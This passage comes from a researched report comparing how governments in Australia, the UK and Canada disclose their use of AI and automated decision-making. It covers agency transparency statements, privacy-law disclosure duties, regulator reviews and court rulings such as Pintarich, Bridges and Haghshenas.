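The statements are short but hard to read. A standard formula based on word and sentence length puts the typical statement at a college reading level, about the same as a mobile app's privacy policy. Pan and colleagues also used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to grade the statements against the government's style guide, and none passed for simple words. That result deserves less weight because the model marked down words as ordinary as "assess" and "prepare", and a human checked only ten of the gradings.

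### What the DTA has changed since the study

Weatherall and colleagues recommended a central list of statements and a clearer account of which bodies must publish. They wanted the Standard to have agencies report separately on public interaction, significant impact and decisions made without human involvement. They also asked the DTA to check statements for basic substance and to consider consequences for agencies that don't comply. They suggested that statements describe an agency's individual uses of AI, which they had found the most useful information.

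The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) acted on the first recommendation within weeks. Its *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (2026) is a page of links, last updated on 26 March, with separate lists for mandatory and voluntary statements. The DTA (2026) announced that all 94 agencies required to publish a statement had done so, and that another 20 had published voluntarily. The page no longer lists the defunct health agency. The mandatory list now includes the Australian Skills Quality Authority, which was missing from the DTA's earlier list although the researchers had found its statement.

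The page makes a practical difference because few people would have guessed where to find the statements. The Digital Transformation Agency released its *List of AI transparency statement URLs* (2026) under freedom of information law in July. The addresses show that the police statement is filed under news features, the communications regulator's is part of a page on planning and priorities, and the electoral commission's is a PDF.

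The rewritten Standard separates interaction from impact, as the researchers had asked. It has no separate question about decisions that AI makes alone, and it still lets agencies leave out individual uses.

The DTA says on the central page that it "does not validate or endorse individual statements", so its 100% figure means only that 94 pages exist, regardless of their content. It says it has used briefings for accountable officials to encourage better statements. Neither the policy nor the Standard sets a penalty, and Weatherall and colleagues doubt that a court would give anyone a remedy for a breach. A separate duty under the Privacy Act will be legally binding from 10 December 2026, but a legal duty may not be enough to secure compliance either. MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner found only four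 of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions had disclosed it as required.

### Revisions recorded by the ANU tracker

The DTA's page links to the latest version of each statement and keeps no history. An agency can quietly soften a commitment, and the old text is lost once the agency overwrites the page. Swift (2025) created *APS AI Tracker* to preserve earlier versions. According to the tracker's *About this tracker* page, he began archiving on 11 November 2025, while attending a minister's launch of the public service's AI plan. The archive therefore lacks the first nine months of statements, including any changes agencies made after the October criticism but before that day.

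By 12 June 2026 the tracker had recorded 436 changes to 112 statements, about four each on average, though the Museum of Australian Democracy alone accounts for 31. APS AI Tracker's *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* also counts three agencies that had yet to publish and 11 that were exempt. It uses a different list of agencies from the DTA's and classifies them on a best-effort basis, so its count of three doesn't disprove the DTA's claim of full compliance.

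The number of changes to the statements is a poor measure of transparency. In one June revision, an agency replaced a link to version 1.1 of the policy with a link to version 2.0. Treasury's 3 June edit mostly split long sentences, though it also added that the department had appointed a chief AI officer. Treasury's February rewrite, by contrast, made a real difference to what the public could learn.

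The tracker also measures how much of each statement is the agency's own writing. It strips out formatting, finds passages that also appear in other agencies' statements or the standard template, and calculates what share of the text is left. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing scored 0%. Copying isn't a breach, and a small agency that only uses Copilot for emails might have nothing to add to the template, but that explanation is less convincing for a department responsible for health, disability and aged care.

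### The duties added in version 2.0

The new policy asks agencies to keep much better information about their AI than they have to publish. It works at the level of the use case, meaning one application of an AI system to one task. A use is in scope if it meets any of these criteria in the Digital Transformation Agency's text:

- its use, misuse or failure could cause more than insignificant harm
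- it will materially influence administrative decisions
- the public may interact with it, or feel a significant effect from it, without human review
- it is designed to use personal, sensitive or security classified information
- the DTA has declared it an elevated risk.

Grammar checkers and other incidental uses are normally out of scope, as are early experiments that can't harm anyone or create privacy or security risks.

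| Duty | Start date | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic position on adopting AI | 15 June 2026 | The agency's staff |
| An accountable owner for each use case in scope | 15 December 2026 | The agency's accountable official |
| Internal register of use cases | 15 December 2026 | The agency; the DTA every six months |
| Impact assessment of new use cases | 15 December 2026 | The agency |
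| The same for existing use cases | 30 April 2027 | The agency |
| Process for handling AI incidents, and ways for staff and the public to report concerns | 15 December 2026 | The agency |
| Training for all staff | 15 December 2026 | The agency's staff |

Suppose a department wants AI to rank grant applications. This use is in scope because the ranking would materially influence decisions. The department has to start an impact assessment at the design stage, using the DTA's tool or its own equivalent, and finish it before launch. The assessment rates the risk before any safeguards (inherent risk) and after them (residual risk). The department records both ratings in the register, along with the owner's name and a description of what the AI does.

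The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires extra steps if the inherent risk is high. The use case owner must explain the rating, the planned safeguards and the remaining risk to the accountable official, and a board or senior executive must govern the project. The department must then review the system at least every 12 months.

The department must also email the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) once it decides to go ahead with a high-risk use. The email should describe the type of AI, its purpose, why the risk is high and any sensitivities. The DTA's *Enable and prepare* shows that version 1.1 already told officials to report new high-risk uses, but the assessment now gives them a common way to decide what counts. Reporting a use doesn't give the DTA a veto. The DTA's *Standard for accountability* says reporting "is not intended to prevent agencies from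 adopting the use case" and will help the government keep an overall view of high-risk AI.

The policy doesn't require any of this to be made public. An agency can choose to publish its register, and the DTA doesn't have to release the registers or high-risk reports it collects. A grant applicant in Canada could read the published impact assessment before the system went live, whereas an Australian applicant might see only a category and a brief overview in the department's statement.

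A few statements give some idea of agencies' internal work on AI. The Department of Finance lists everyday uses such as writing code and preparing minutes. Staff who want to use AI in ways its central approvals don't cover must complete an impact assessment and register the use, according to the copy of the statement kept by the APS AI Tracker. In January 2026 the Department of Social Services set a target of 1 December for assessing its use cases under a formal framework, two weeks before the policy's deadline.

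The registers would make a far better public list than the statements do. Each entry must include at least a description, the type of AI, its lifecycle stage and both risk ratings. The DTA could combine the files that agencies email to it into one document, with some redactions for security. Even a yearly count of each agency's high-risk uses would give Australians information that transparency statements don't have to include.

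## Australia's legal duty to disclose automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, Australian federal agencies and many businesses must explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in significant decisions about people. Parliament added this duty to the Privacy Act in December 2024 and gave organisations two years to prepare. The duty applies to decisions made after it starts, even if the organisation collected the personal data earlier, according to *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

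The regulator is the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which oversees both privacy and freedom of information. It announced its guidance on 30 September, ten weeks before the start date, in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). The guidance matters because the Act leaves several important terms open to interpretation, although a court could interpret them differently from the OAIC.

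### The test for disclosure

The duty applies only if the organisation has "arranged for" a computer program to do something. The OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) interprets "computer program" broadly, to include spreadsheet formulas as well as generative AI. Robodebt's software would have counted, although the AI transparency statements could have left it out. If a department hires a company to screen job applicants with a program, the department has arranged for its use and must disclose it. A company that only hosts software for others doesn't have to disclose it.

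The program must also use personal information about the individual the decision affects. A tool that reads a claimant's payslips meets this condition, but a model that forecasts demand for public housing from anonymous statistics does not.

The program must also either make the decision or do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. According to the explanatory memorandum, the government's official guide to the bill, "substantially" means that what the program does is a key factor in a human's decision, and "directly" means that it has a direct connection with that decision. OAIC gives the example of a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline. The spreadsheet is covered if staff rely heavily on the score to decide whom to help first, but not if it only calculates a caller's age from a date of birth.

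That second example is complicated by age pension claims, where the applicant's age can decide the claim. The memorandum also treats adding up numbers as too minor to meet the test, but Robodebt's averaging should still have met it, since it largely determined whether a person owed a debt.

The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, has called this part of the test "high and narrow". It warned in *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) that organisations might avoid disclosure by having a human nominally approve what a program had in practice decided. The September guidance seems to reflect this concern. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* reports that human approval does not exempt a program, and that the relevant factors include how much the official relies on the output and whether they can override it.

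Finally, it must be reasonable to expect the decision to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The effect can be good or bad, and refusing or failing to decide also counts. The Act's examples are granting or refusing a benefit under legislation, affecting a person's rights under a contract, and affecting access to a significant service. The OAIC adds that a decision can be significant for a child or a vulnerable person even if it would matter little to most people.

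### What the privacy policy must say

If a program meets the test, the privacy policy must state:

- the kinds of personal information that such programs use
- the kinds of decisions that programs make alone
- the kinds of decisions that humans make with substantial and direct help from a program.

AI transparency statements don't have to separate the last two.

The policy describes kinds of decisions, so it doesn't have to explain any individual one. Under this duty, an agency need not tell people that a program assessed their case, give them reasons for the result or offer them a human review, though other laws may give people some of these rights. It also doesn't have to publish source code or commercially confidential details. The OAIC calls the duty "less onerous" than Western Australia's, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Bodies covered by the state's law must notify people about significant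 automated decisions, explain the automation on request and let them ask for human intervention.

The Law Council predicted that many organisations would write generic statements, such as a warning that a program may use any information in an application to help process it. It thought this would satisfy the Act while telling people almost nothing. That may be too pessimistic, since "any information" hardly identifies a kind of information, and the OAIC expects policies to be meaningful. But even a good policy helps only people who read it, and the Law Council doubts that it would protect some people with cognitive impairments or limited English in practice.

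### A welfare tool and a staff chatbot

Suppose a benefits agency uses a program to assess claims for help with rent. The program reads each claimant's income, rent and household details, grants straightforward claims by itself, and sends the others to an officer with a recommendation. The duty clearly applies because the agency has arranged for the program's use, and the program uses personal information and affects a benefit under legislation. The agency's privacy policy would have to list the automatic approvals as decisions the program makes alone, and the officer's decisions as ones it assists.

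If the officer refused her claim, a claimant could learn from the policy that a program had probably influenced the result, but not which income figure the program had used for her or what it had recommended.

Staff chatbots are harder to classify because one chatbot can do many jobs. OAIC's issues paper describes a hypothetical aged-care agency whose staff use a chatbot to summarise applicants' profiles and recommend who is eligible for support. A human always makes the final decision. The paper leaves open whether this use meets the test, but under the September guidance it almost certainly would if staff gave the recommendation much weight.

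If the same staff used the chatbot only to improve the wording of their emails, the agency would have nothing to disclose. HopgoodGanim Lawyers say summarising a document is generally outside the duty too, unless the summary substantially informs a significant decision. This exception could cover a lot of government work. An officer who reads a two-paragraph summary of a 40-page medical file may never see a fact the chatbot left out, even if the chatbot made no recommendation.

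Agencies will need to know how their staff use chatbots as well as which ones they have bought. The OAIC says an employer has arranged for a program if it "permits or directs" staff to use an AI chat tool to draft performance assessments that determine promotions. If an officer breaks the rules by pasting a claimant's file into a public chatbot, the agency might not have to disclose that use because it did not permit it, although the effect on the claimant could be the same.

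### Which public bodies the duty covers

The duty covers more of the federal government than the AI transparency policy does. The Privacy Act's definition of an agency includes many bodies with a separate legal identity, such as the National Disability Insurance Agency, which doesn't have to publish a transparency statement. It also includes the Department of Defence, whose whole portfolio is outside the AI policy.

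As Weatherall and colleagues note, the Act binds many but not all Commonwealth agencies. It exempts the main intelligence services, including the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation and the Australian Secret Intelligence Service, as well as the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission. It covers the administrative work of federal courts but not their judicial work. State and territory agencies generally follow their own privacy laws, and most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt.

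### The regulator's powers and penalties

The 2024 amendments let the OAIC penalise a defective privacy policy without proving that it harmed anyone. The OAIC can issue an infringement notice, which demands a set payment without a court case, or a compliance notice, which orders an organisation to fix a problem. *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for a policy that lacks required content at A$66,000. This would be a modest sum for a bank or a large department.

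On 3 December 2026, a week before the new duty was due to start, OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices. The notices followed a check, begun in January, of 60 organisations' privacy practices. *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* (Crotty, 2026) describes the recipients as businesses and lists poor explanations of how they collected data in person among the common problems. The notices can't have concerned the disclosure of automated decisions, but they suggest that OAIC is willing to act on what organisations tell the public.

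It is less certain whether a federal agency could be fined. The issues paper shows that the duty carries civil penalties, but it doesn't explain how those penalties apply to the government. Any fine would mostly move money from one part of the federal budget to another.

OAIC's other powers do apply to agencies. It can investigate an agency's privacy policy on its own initiative and make a formal determination that requires changes. It has made determinations against large departments. In 2021 it found that the Department of Home Affairs had breached the privacy of thousands of people in immigration detention by publishing their details online, and it ordered the department to pay compensation. An omission from a privacy policy is a much less serious matter, and OAIC has so far taken a gentle approach to agencies that are vague about automation.

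### The January 2026 review of agencies' websites

Agencies already had a related duty under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires them to publish their decision-making powers and their "operational information", meaning the rules, practices and similar material they use in decisions affecting the public. In October 2025 OAIC checked the websites of 23 agencies that had legislative authority to automate decisions, to see whether a member of the public could find out if they did so.

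The OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* found that 13 agencies mentioned automated decisions in some form, but only four confirmed making them.

| What OAIC found | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Agency disclosed that it automates decisions and explained how | 0 |
| Agency disclosed that it automates decisions, without a clear account of how | 4 |
| Agency mentioned automated decisions but did not confirm using them | 9 |
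| Agency did not mention them, and OAIC found no outside evidence of use | 9 |
| Agency did not mention them, but outside evidence suggested use | 1 |

The four agencies that disclosed their use of automated decisions were the tax office, Services Australia, the Department of Veterans' Affairs and the health department. Veterans' Affairs listed the services and laws involved, and the tax office published a readable case study on one kind of tax credit. None of the 23 agencies had published a policy or guidelines on automated decisions. According to The Medical Republic's *Automated decision-making transparency slammed by OAIC*, the health department's disclosure left much unexplained, and the public should get a better account of two of its assessment tools.

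The review doesn't prove that the other 19 agencies broke the law. OAIC did not ask any of them whether they automated decisions, and an agency with the legal power to do so may never have used it. OAIC could not identify 74% of the agencies as using automation, but the Law Council cites this figure as the share that "had not disclosed their use". OAIC's summary counts two agencies that probably automated decisions without disclosing it, while its detailed results cite outside evidence for three.

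One of these cases shows why a duty limited to AI isn't enough. A regulatory agency stated that it did not use AI in compliance work or decisions without human oversight. OAIC found that the agency's online portal calculated fees automatically, which the agency had not disclosed. The agency's statement could still be true, because a program doesn't need AI to calculate a fee. The Privacy Act duty covers ordinary software too, although a routine fee might not affect anyone significantly enough to require disclosure.

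The OAIC named agencies only for good practice and did not criticise any identifiable agency. It had some reason to be lenient, since its own guidelines did not yet tell agencies to publish information about automated decisions. By May 2026 it was consulting on a revision that would tell them to do so. The Freedom of Information Act also bars an agency from disadvantaging a person by applying an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule.

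### How courts treat a decision made by machine

Australian courts can overturn an unlawful decision whether or not a computer helped to make it, as the Robodebt cases showed. Establishing that there was a decision at all is sometimes harder. In *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond* (1990), the High Court held that a decision must generally be final or have practical effect to be open to judicial review. A person may therefore be unable to challenge a program's risk score on its own, but could challenge an officer's refusal based on it.

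The leading case on computer-generated output is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office sent Pintarich a letter that appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, with a lump sum. An officer had produced the letter by entering details into a computer template. Pintarich paid the lump sum, but the tax office later asked for more interest. The Full Federal Court ruled against him two to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and that nobody had reached a conclusion about waiving the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the law had to adapt to automated systems and that people should be able to rely on such a letter.

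Legislation often avoids this difficulty. Since 2001, social security law has allowed the head of the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and it treats those decisions as that person's own, so a claimant can seek review in the usual way. The OAIC counted 64 statutes with provisions on automated decisions. Parliament has added these provisions one at a time over about 25 years. Where a statute has no such provision, *Pintarich* leaves the status of a fully automated result in doubt.

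### The proposal for a general law

The Robodebt royal commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. The Privacy Act duty will let people read that an agency automates certain decisions, but it won't provide the route to review or the expert scrutiny of algorithms that the commission also wanted.

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on such a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. The Law Council asked for an audit of all government uses of automation in administrative decisions, and for laws that expressly authorise each use. It also wanted agencies to assess a system before using it, tell people when automation plays a significant part in a decision, and provide reasons that a human can explain. The Canadian directive already requires some of these measures by administrative rule,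 whereas the Law Council wants them in legislation.

Progress since then has been slow. The OAIC reported in January 2026 that the department was developing the framework, and in May it reported that this work was still under way. The Law Council again called for binding rules in July. No bill appears to have reached Parliament by early December, more than three years after the royal commission reported.

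## Transparency rights in UK and Canadian law

If a department publishes nothing about its software, or publishes something vague, the administrative rules in the UK and Canada don't let the person whose visa or benefit is at stake compel a proper disclosure. In the UK, that person has to rely on data protection, freedom of information and equality legislation, which also binds councils and police forces. Canadian federal law offers less, although Quebec gives people rights similar to the UK's. The strongest rights in the UK and Quebec apply only when no human plays a real part in the decision, which excludes a lot of government software.

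### Automated decisions under the UK GDPR

The UK GDPR is the version of the EU's data protection regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. It used to bar organisations from leaving a significant decision about someone entirely to a machine, unless a contract made this necessary, the law authorised it or the person explicitly consented. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that ban with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

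The right depends on two tests. The decision must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way, and there must be "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. If a decision meets both tests, the public body must have safeguards that:

- give the person information about the decision
- let them make representations about it
- let them obtain human intervention
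- let them contest it.

If a council's program, by itself, refused a claim for help with rent, the council would have to tell the claimant about the decision and let her ask a member of staff to intervene. The Act doesn't set a deadline for this or specify how much detail the council must give, but ministers can settle such points in regulations and add further safeguards.

The old restrictions still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion. An organisation can use such data in a fully automated significant decision only with explicit consent, or if a contract or the law provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest. This is less of an obstacle for government than for a company, because Parliament can supply the legal basis. For example, the Social Security Act 1998 already lets computers make benefit decisions.

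The police have separate, weaker rules that apply only to decisions with adverse effects. A force can skip the four safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation or national security, as long as a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A suspect might therefore never learn that a program made the original decision. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision falls outside that definition if an officer could intervene, even if the officer never does.

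### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The Act doesn't define meaningful human involvement. It only requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. On that reading, an official's involvement isn't meaningful if they approve whatever the system produces, have no power to overrule it, or see the case only after the decision letter has gone out.

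It would have been difficult to decide whether officers were meaningfully involved in decisions made with the Home Office's old visa-streaming tool. Managers' daily targets gave an officer six minutes for a green application and 18 for a red one, based on a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. Officers sometimes made decisions that went against the tool's colour rating, so the Home Office could have argued that their involvement was meaningful, at least for red applications.

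Applicants with a red rating had the most reason to complain, but the extra human attention they received would have made it harder for them to claim rights under Article 22C. Someone whose visa was approved by a machine would have had all four safeguards without needing them. The same problem arises with any system that approves easy cases automatically and labels the rest for an official to decide.

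It is also hard for an outsider to tell whether a decision had meaningful human involvement. A public body that believes its staff are meaningfully involved has no duty under these articles to tell anyone about the software. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the human involvement test inconsistently, and in recruitment the regulator found fewer safeguards than the law required.

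The ICO published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Wiggin's *Automated decision making* says the regulator proposes to interpret "decision" broadly. If that interpretation covered some risk ratings, the rights could apply before an officer opens the file. Ministers could also settle the matter, since the Act lets them specify by regulation when human involvement is or isn't meaningful.

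### Access and freedom of information requests

Someone who can't use Article 22C can still ask a public body for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, and the body must usually reply within a month. This right applies whether a human or a computer made the decision, so in principle it covers a risk rating on the requester's file. The body can refuse under various exemptions, including those for preventing crime and controlling immigration, the areas where governments are most inclined to use risk ratings.

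A freedom of information request is better for finding out how a system works in general. Anyone can make one, and the public body normally has 20 working days to reply. The exemptions are mostly the same ones that departments apply to their transparency records, but here the requester can challenge the department's decision by complaining to the ICO and then appealing to a tribunal, either of which can order disclosure. Scotland has its own Act and commissioner for Scottish public bodies.

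Freedom of information requests have uncovered information that transparency records don't have to include. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal analysis of the model that the Department for Work and Pensions uses to decide which claims for Universal Credit advances to check for fraud. It found a statistically significant disparity in how the model treated different groups. The charity had to know enough about the model to request the analysis, and published records are one of the few sources of such information for outsiders.

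### The equality duty and the Bridges judgment

The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in Great Britain to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. It applies to how a body exercises its functions, whether or not a human makes the final decision. The leading case on its application to software is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020.

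South Wales Police scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. An officer checked any possible match before anyone intervened. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, brought a legal challenge after the police used the system near him on a shopping street in December 2017 and outside an arms fair the following March. He lost in the High Court but succeeded on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal. The Court of Appeal held that the legal framework left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection impact assessment was deficient.

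The third ground was the equality duty. Nobody had proved that the software was biased, and an expert witness said he couldn't tell without details of the faces used to train it. The manufacturer regarded those details as commercially confidential. The court accepted that this might be understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police, who couldn't delegate the duty. They should have taken reasonable steps to find out, themselves or through independent testing, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. Having an officer check each match wasn't enough, partly because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

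*Bridges* therefore applies to the assisted decisions that Article 22C doesn't cover. Challengers can also use it without access to the code, because the question is whether the public body investigated the risk. The equality duty is only about process, so a force that tests its software properly, finds a small disparity and has good reasons to continue using it may well have complied. The duty doesn't require the force to publish the test, although publishing is a convenient way to show that the test took place. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test their facial recognition software, and the results came out in 2023.

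Bridges received a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. The court didn't ban facial recognition, and he had not asked for compensation.

### Lord Clement-Jones's bill

In September 2024, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill to turn several of the UK's administrative rules into statutory duties. Wiggin's *AI in the Public Sector* explains that the bill would have made public authorities complete an algorithmic impact assessment, as Canadian departments do, and provided for an independent dispute resolution service. The bill would also have required transparency standards for algorithmic and automated decision-making systems.

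The dispute service would have been the biggest change for individuals. At present, someone who suspects an algorithm misjudged them often has to choose between a complaint to the ICO, which can deal only with data protection, and judicial review, which is expensive and has a time limit of about three months.

The House of Lords held its third reading debate on 7 February 2025, according to Parallel Parliament, and sent the bill to the Commons, where it received only a first reading, which is a formality. Westminster Brief's page on the bill (2024) shows no activity after that day. The bill appears to have lapsed with the 2024–26 session, as private members' bills without government support usually do.

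### Breaking a published policy in the UK

British courts sometimes overturn a decision because officials ignored their own published policy, even though the policy is not legislation. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences while it considered deporting them, but between 2006 and 2008 it secretly detained nearly all of them. The Supreme Court held that a public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, and that the detention was unlawful. The claimants received only nominal damages, because the Home Office would have detained them even if it had followed the published policy.

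*Mandalia v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2015) is closer to an ordinary administrative decision. A student who wanted to extend his stay had to show that he had held enough money throughout a 28-day period, but his bank statement covered only 22 days. Home Office instructions told caseworkers to ask for missing evidence in such cases before refusing. The Home Office refused his application without asking him, and the Supreme Court quashed the refusal.

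Both policies set out how officials should treat the person whose case they were handling. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mostly sets out what departments should publish for everyone, so a claimant would struggle to show that a missing record made the decision in their own case unlawful. In England and Wales, the High Court must also normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error. No reported case appears to have tested the ATRS in this way.

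A record's contents may be more useful to a claimant than the duty to publish it. According to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's record for its MOT risk rating, the agency disciplines testers only on evidence other than the rating. If the agency suspended a tester because of a red rating alone, the tester could cite the record and argue, as in *Mandalia*, that the agency had to keep to its stated practice. A department that never published a record would have made no such commitment, which gives departments an incentive not to publish.

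### Quebec's duty to inform people

Quebec has the strongest law of this kind in Canada. Since September 2023, section 65.2 of its Act on access to public bodies' documents and the protection of personal information has required a public body to tell a person if it used their personal information to make a decision exclusively by automated processing. It must do this no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, the body must also disclose the information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it. The person has a right to have the information corrected, and must get a chance to put their case to a staff member who is able to review the decision.

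The duty binds municipalities, schools and hospitals as well as provincial departments. It is broader than the UK's in one respect, since the decision doesn't have to be significant. But the section doesn't specify whether a human's role must be meaningful, so it is less clear whether a nominal sign-off would avoid the duty.

If the section had applied to Robodebt, the department would have had to reveal its use of income averaging to anyone who asked about a fully automated debt. The section might not have covered Deanna Amato's debt, because an official worked through the steps.

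Quebec's privacy and access regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, can investigate public bodies and order them to comply. It can also impose large administrative penalties, but only on private companies.

### Ontario's and Manitoba's unfinished laws

Ontario passed the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* in November 2024. Under the Act, public bodies would have to give the public information about their use of AI, manage its risks, adopt an accountability framework and have a person oversee certain uses. The Act could apply widely, since its definition of a public sector entity includes municipalities, school boards and children's aid societies.

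Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025) brought sections 1 to 16 of the Act, which include all the AI provisions, into force on 29 January 2025. The AI duties apply only to bodies and circumstances specified in regulations, and the government seems to have made no such regulations, so the duties don't yet bind anybody. The law firm Hicks Morley (2026) pointed out the omission in March, when the province filed its first two regulations under the Act. Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* page says those two regulations started on 1 July 2026 and deal with cyber security and with school boards that share pupils' data.

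Ontario's privacy commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, criticised the province's public-sector AI law for lacking explicit independent oversight (Singh, 2024, *New Ontario law regulating AI in public sector has significant shortcomings*). Christopher Parsons, an official at the commissioner's office, later called the law "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*).

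Even with regulations in place, the Act would limit what people can do about a breach. Under section 13, failure to comply "does not affect the validity" of any decision. If a town refused someone a service using an undisclosed AI system, the refusal would still stand unless the person found another legal ground for challenging it. Under section 12, the Act also creates no private law duty of care, which makes it hard to use in a negligence claim. Although the duty would be statutory, it could be less useful to the person affected than the Home Office's internal instructions were to Mandalia.

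Manitoba has taken a similar approach. Its Act on AI and cyber security in the public sector received royal assent on 1 June 2026, according to Fillmore Riley's *Manitoba's new AI and cybersecurity governance framework for the public sector*. The act was not yet in force when the firm wrote, and many of its requirements also depend on future regulations.

### The federal Privacy Act review

Canada's federal Privacy Act dates from 1983 and gives people a right to see and correct the personal information that government holds about them, but it has no specific rules on automated decisions. The government launched a review on 2 April 2026, and Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) proposes to write some of the directive's requirements into the Act. The Secretariat acknowledges that the directive "is not law" and covers only about 100 departments, whereas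 the Privacy Act covers more than 250 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is one of the institutions that only the Act covers.

Under the proposals, an institution would have to notify people when an automated decision system makes or supports a decision that directly affects them. On request, it would have to explain how the system supported the decision and which personal data it used. A person who thought the system had made a mistake, or had relied on wrong or incomplete data, could ask for a human review.

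| | UK GDPR | Quebec | Federal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers decisions that software only supports | No, if the human involvement is meaningful | No | Yes |
| When the person finds out | No deadline in the Act | By the time the body announces the decision | Before the system uses their data, or as soon as reasonably possible afterwards |
| Explanation | Information about the decision | Data, reasons and principal factors, on request | Data used and how the system supported the decision, on request |
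| Human review | Yes | Yes, by staff in a position to review the decision | Yes, if the person suspects an error |
| Status | In force | In force | Consultation closed; report due in winter 2026–27 |

Including supported decisions would make the Canadian right much broader than the other two. For example, it would cover an immigration officer's refusal after a triage tool had labelled the application complex. However, the proposal treats the explanation mainly as a way to correct data, which is a weakness. In Amato's case, the tax office's annual figure was accurate, but the department used it wrongly. The Canadian right would also need to let people dispute the method, and it is unclear whether the phrase "made a mistake" is broad enough for that.

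The review would also legally require privacy impact assessments when a programme uses personal data to make decisions about people. Government policy already requires institutions to complete these assessments. Institutions would send each one to the Privacy Commissioner and might have to publish a plain-language summary. Exceptions to the notice requirement would have to be limited and set out in the Act, but the paper doesn't specify them.

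Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne supports many of the proposals, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026). But Information Commissioner Caroline Maynard warns in the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026) that the government has not sufficiently examined the effects on the public's right of access to information. ICLMG (2026), a Canadian civil liberties coalition, objects to a proposal that would let institutions refuse requests for personal data by having the requester declared vexatious. This could happen to a person who keeps asking how a program reached its result.

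The consultation closed on 10 July. According to Shadow AI Watch (2026), the Secretariat has promised to report the findings in winter 2026–27. ICLMG notes that the government is not committed to attaching draft amendments.

### Whether Bill C-36 covers government

The government introduced a different privacy bill, C-36, on 15 June 2026. It would replace much of the law on how companies handle personal data, and it includes provisions on automated decisions. It would not give people new rights against federal departments. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) explains that the bill covers personal information that organisations handle in the course of commercial activities, along with certain employees' information. A company that sells software to a department might have duties under the bill for its own use of data, but the department's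 decisions would stay under the Privacy Act.

Canada's approach to penalties differs between the private and public sectors. Gowling WLG, a law firm, reports that a company could face an administrative penalty of up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater, and more for certain offences. The Privacy Act paper's sections on automated decisions mention no fines. According to Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), the bill was awaiting its second reading debate in the summer.

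### Federal Court rulings on Chinook

Most Canadian case law on government software comes from people challenging visa or permit refusals by IRCC, the immigration department. Many of them have complained about Chinook, the spreadsheet-based tool officers use to process applications. The leading authority is still *Haghshenas v Canada*, as Law360 Canada confirmed in July 2026.

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, wanted a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in Canada. The officer found his revenue projections speculative and was not satisfied that he would leave when his permit expired. Haghshenas argued that the refusal was based on artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook. The Federal Court (2023) held that a visa officer had made the decision, although artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input. The test was reasonableness, "whether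 or not artificial intelligence was used". Justice Brown thought any other approach would "elevate process over substance".

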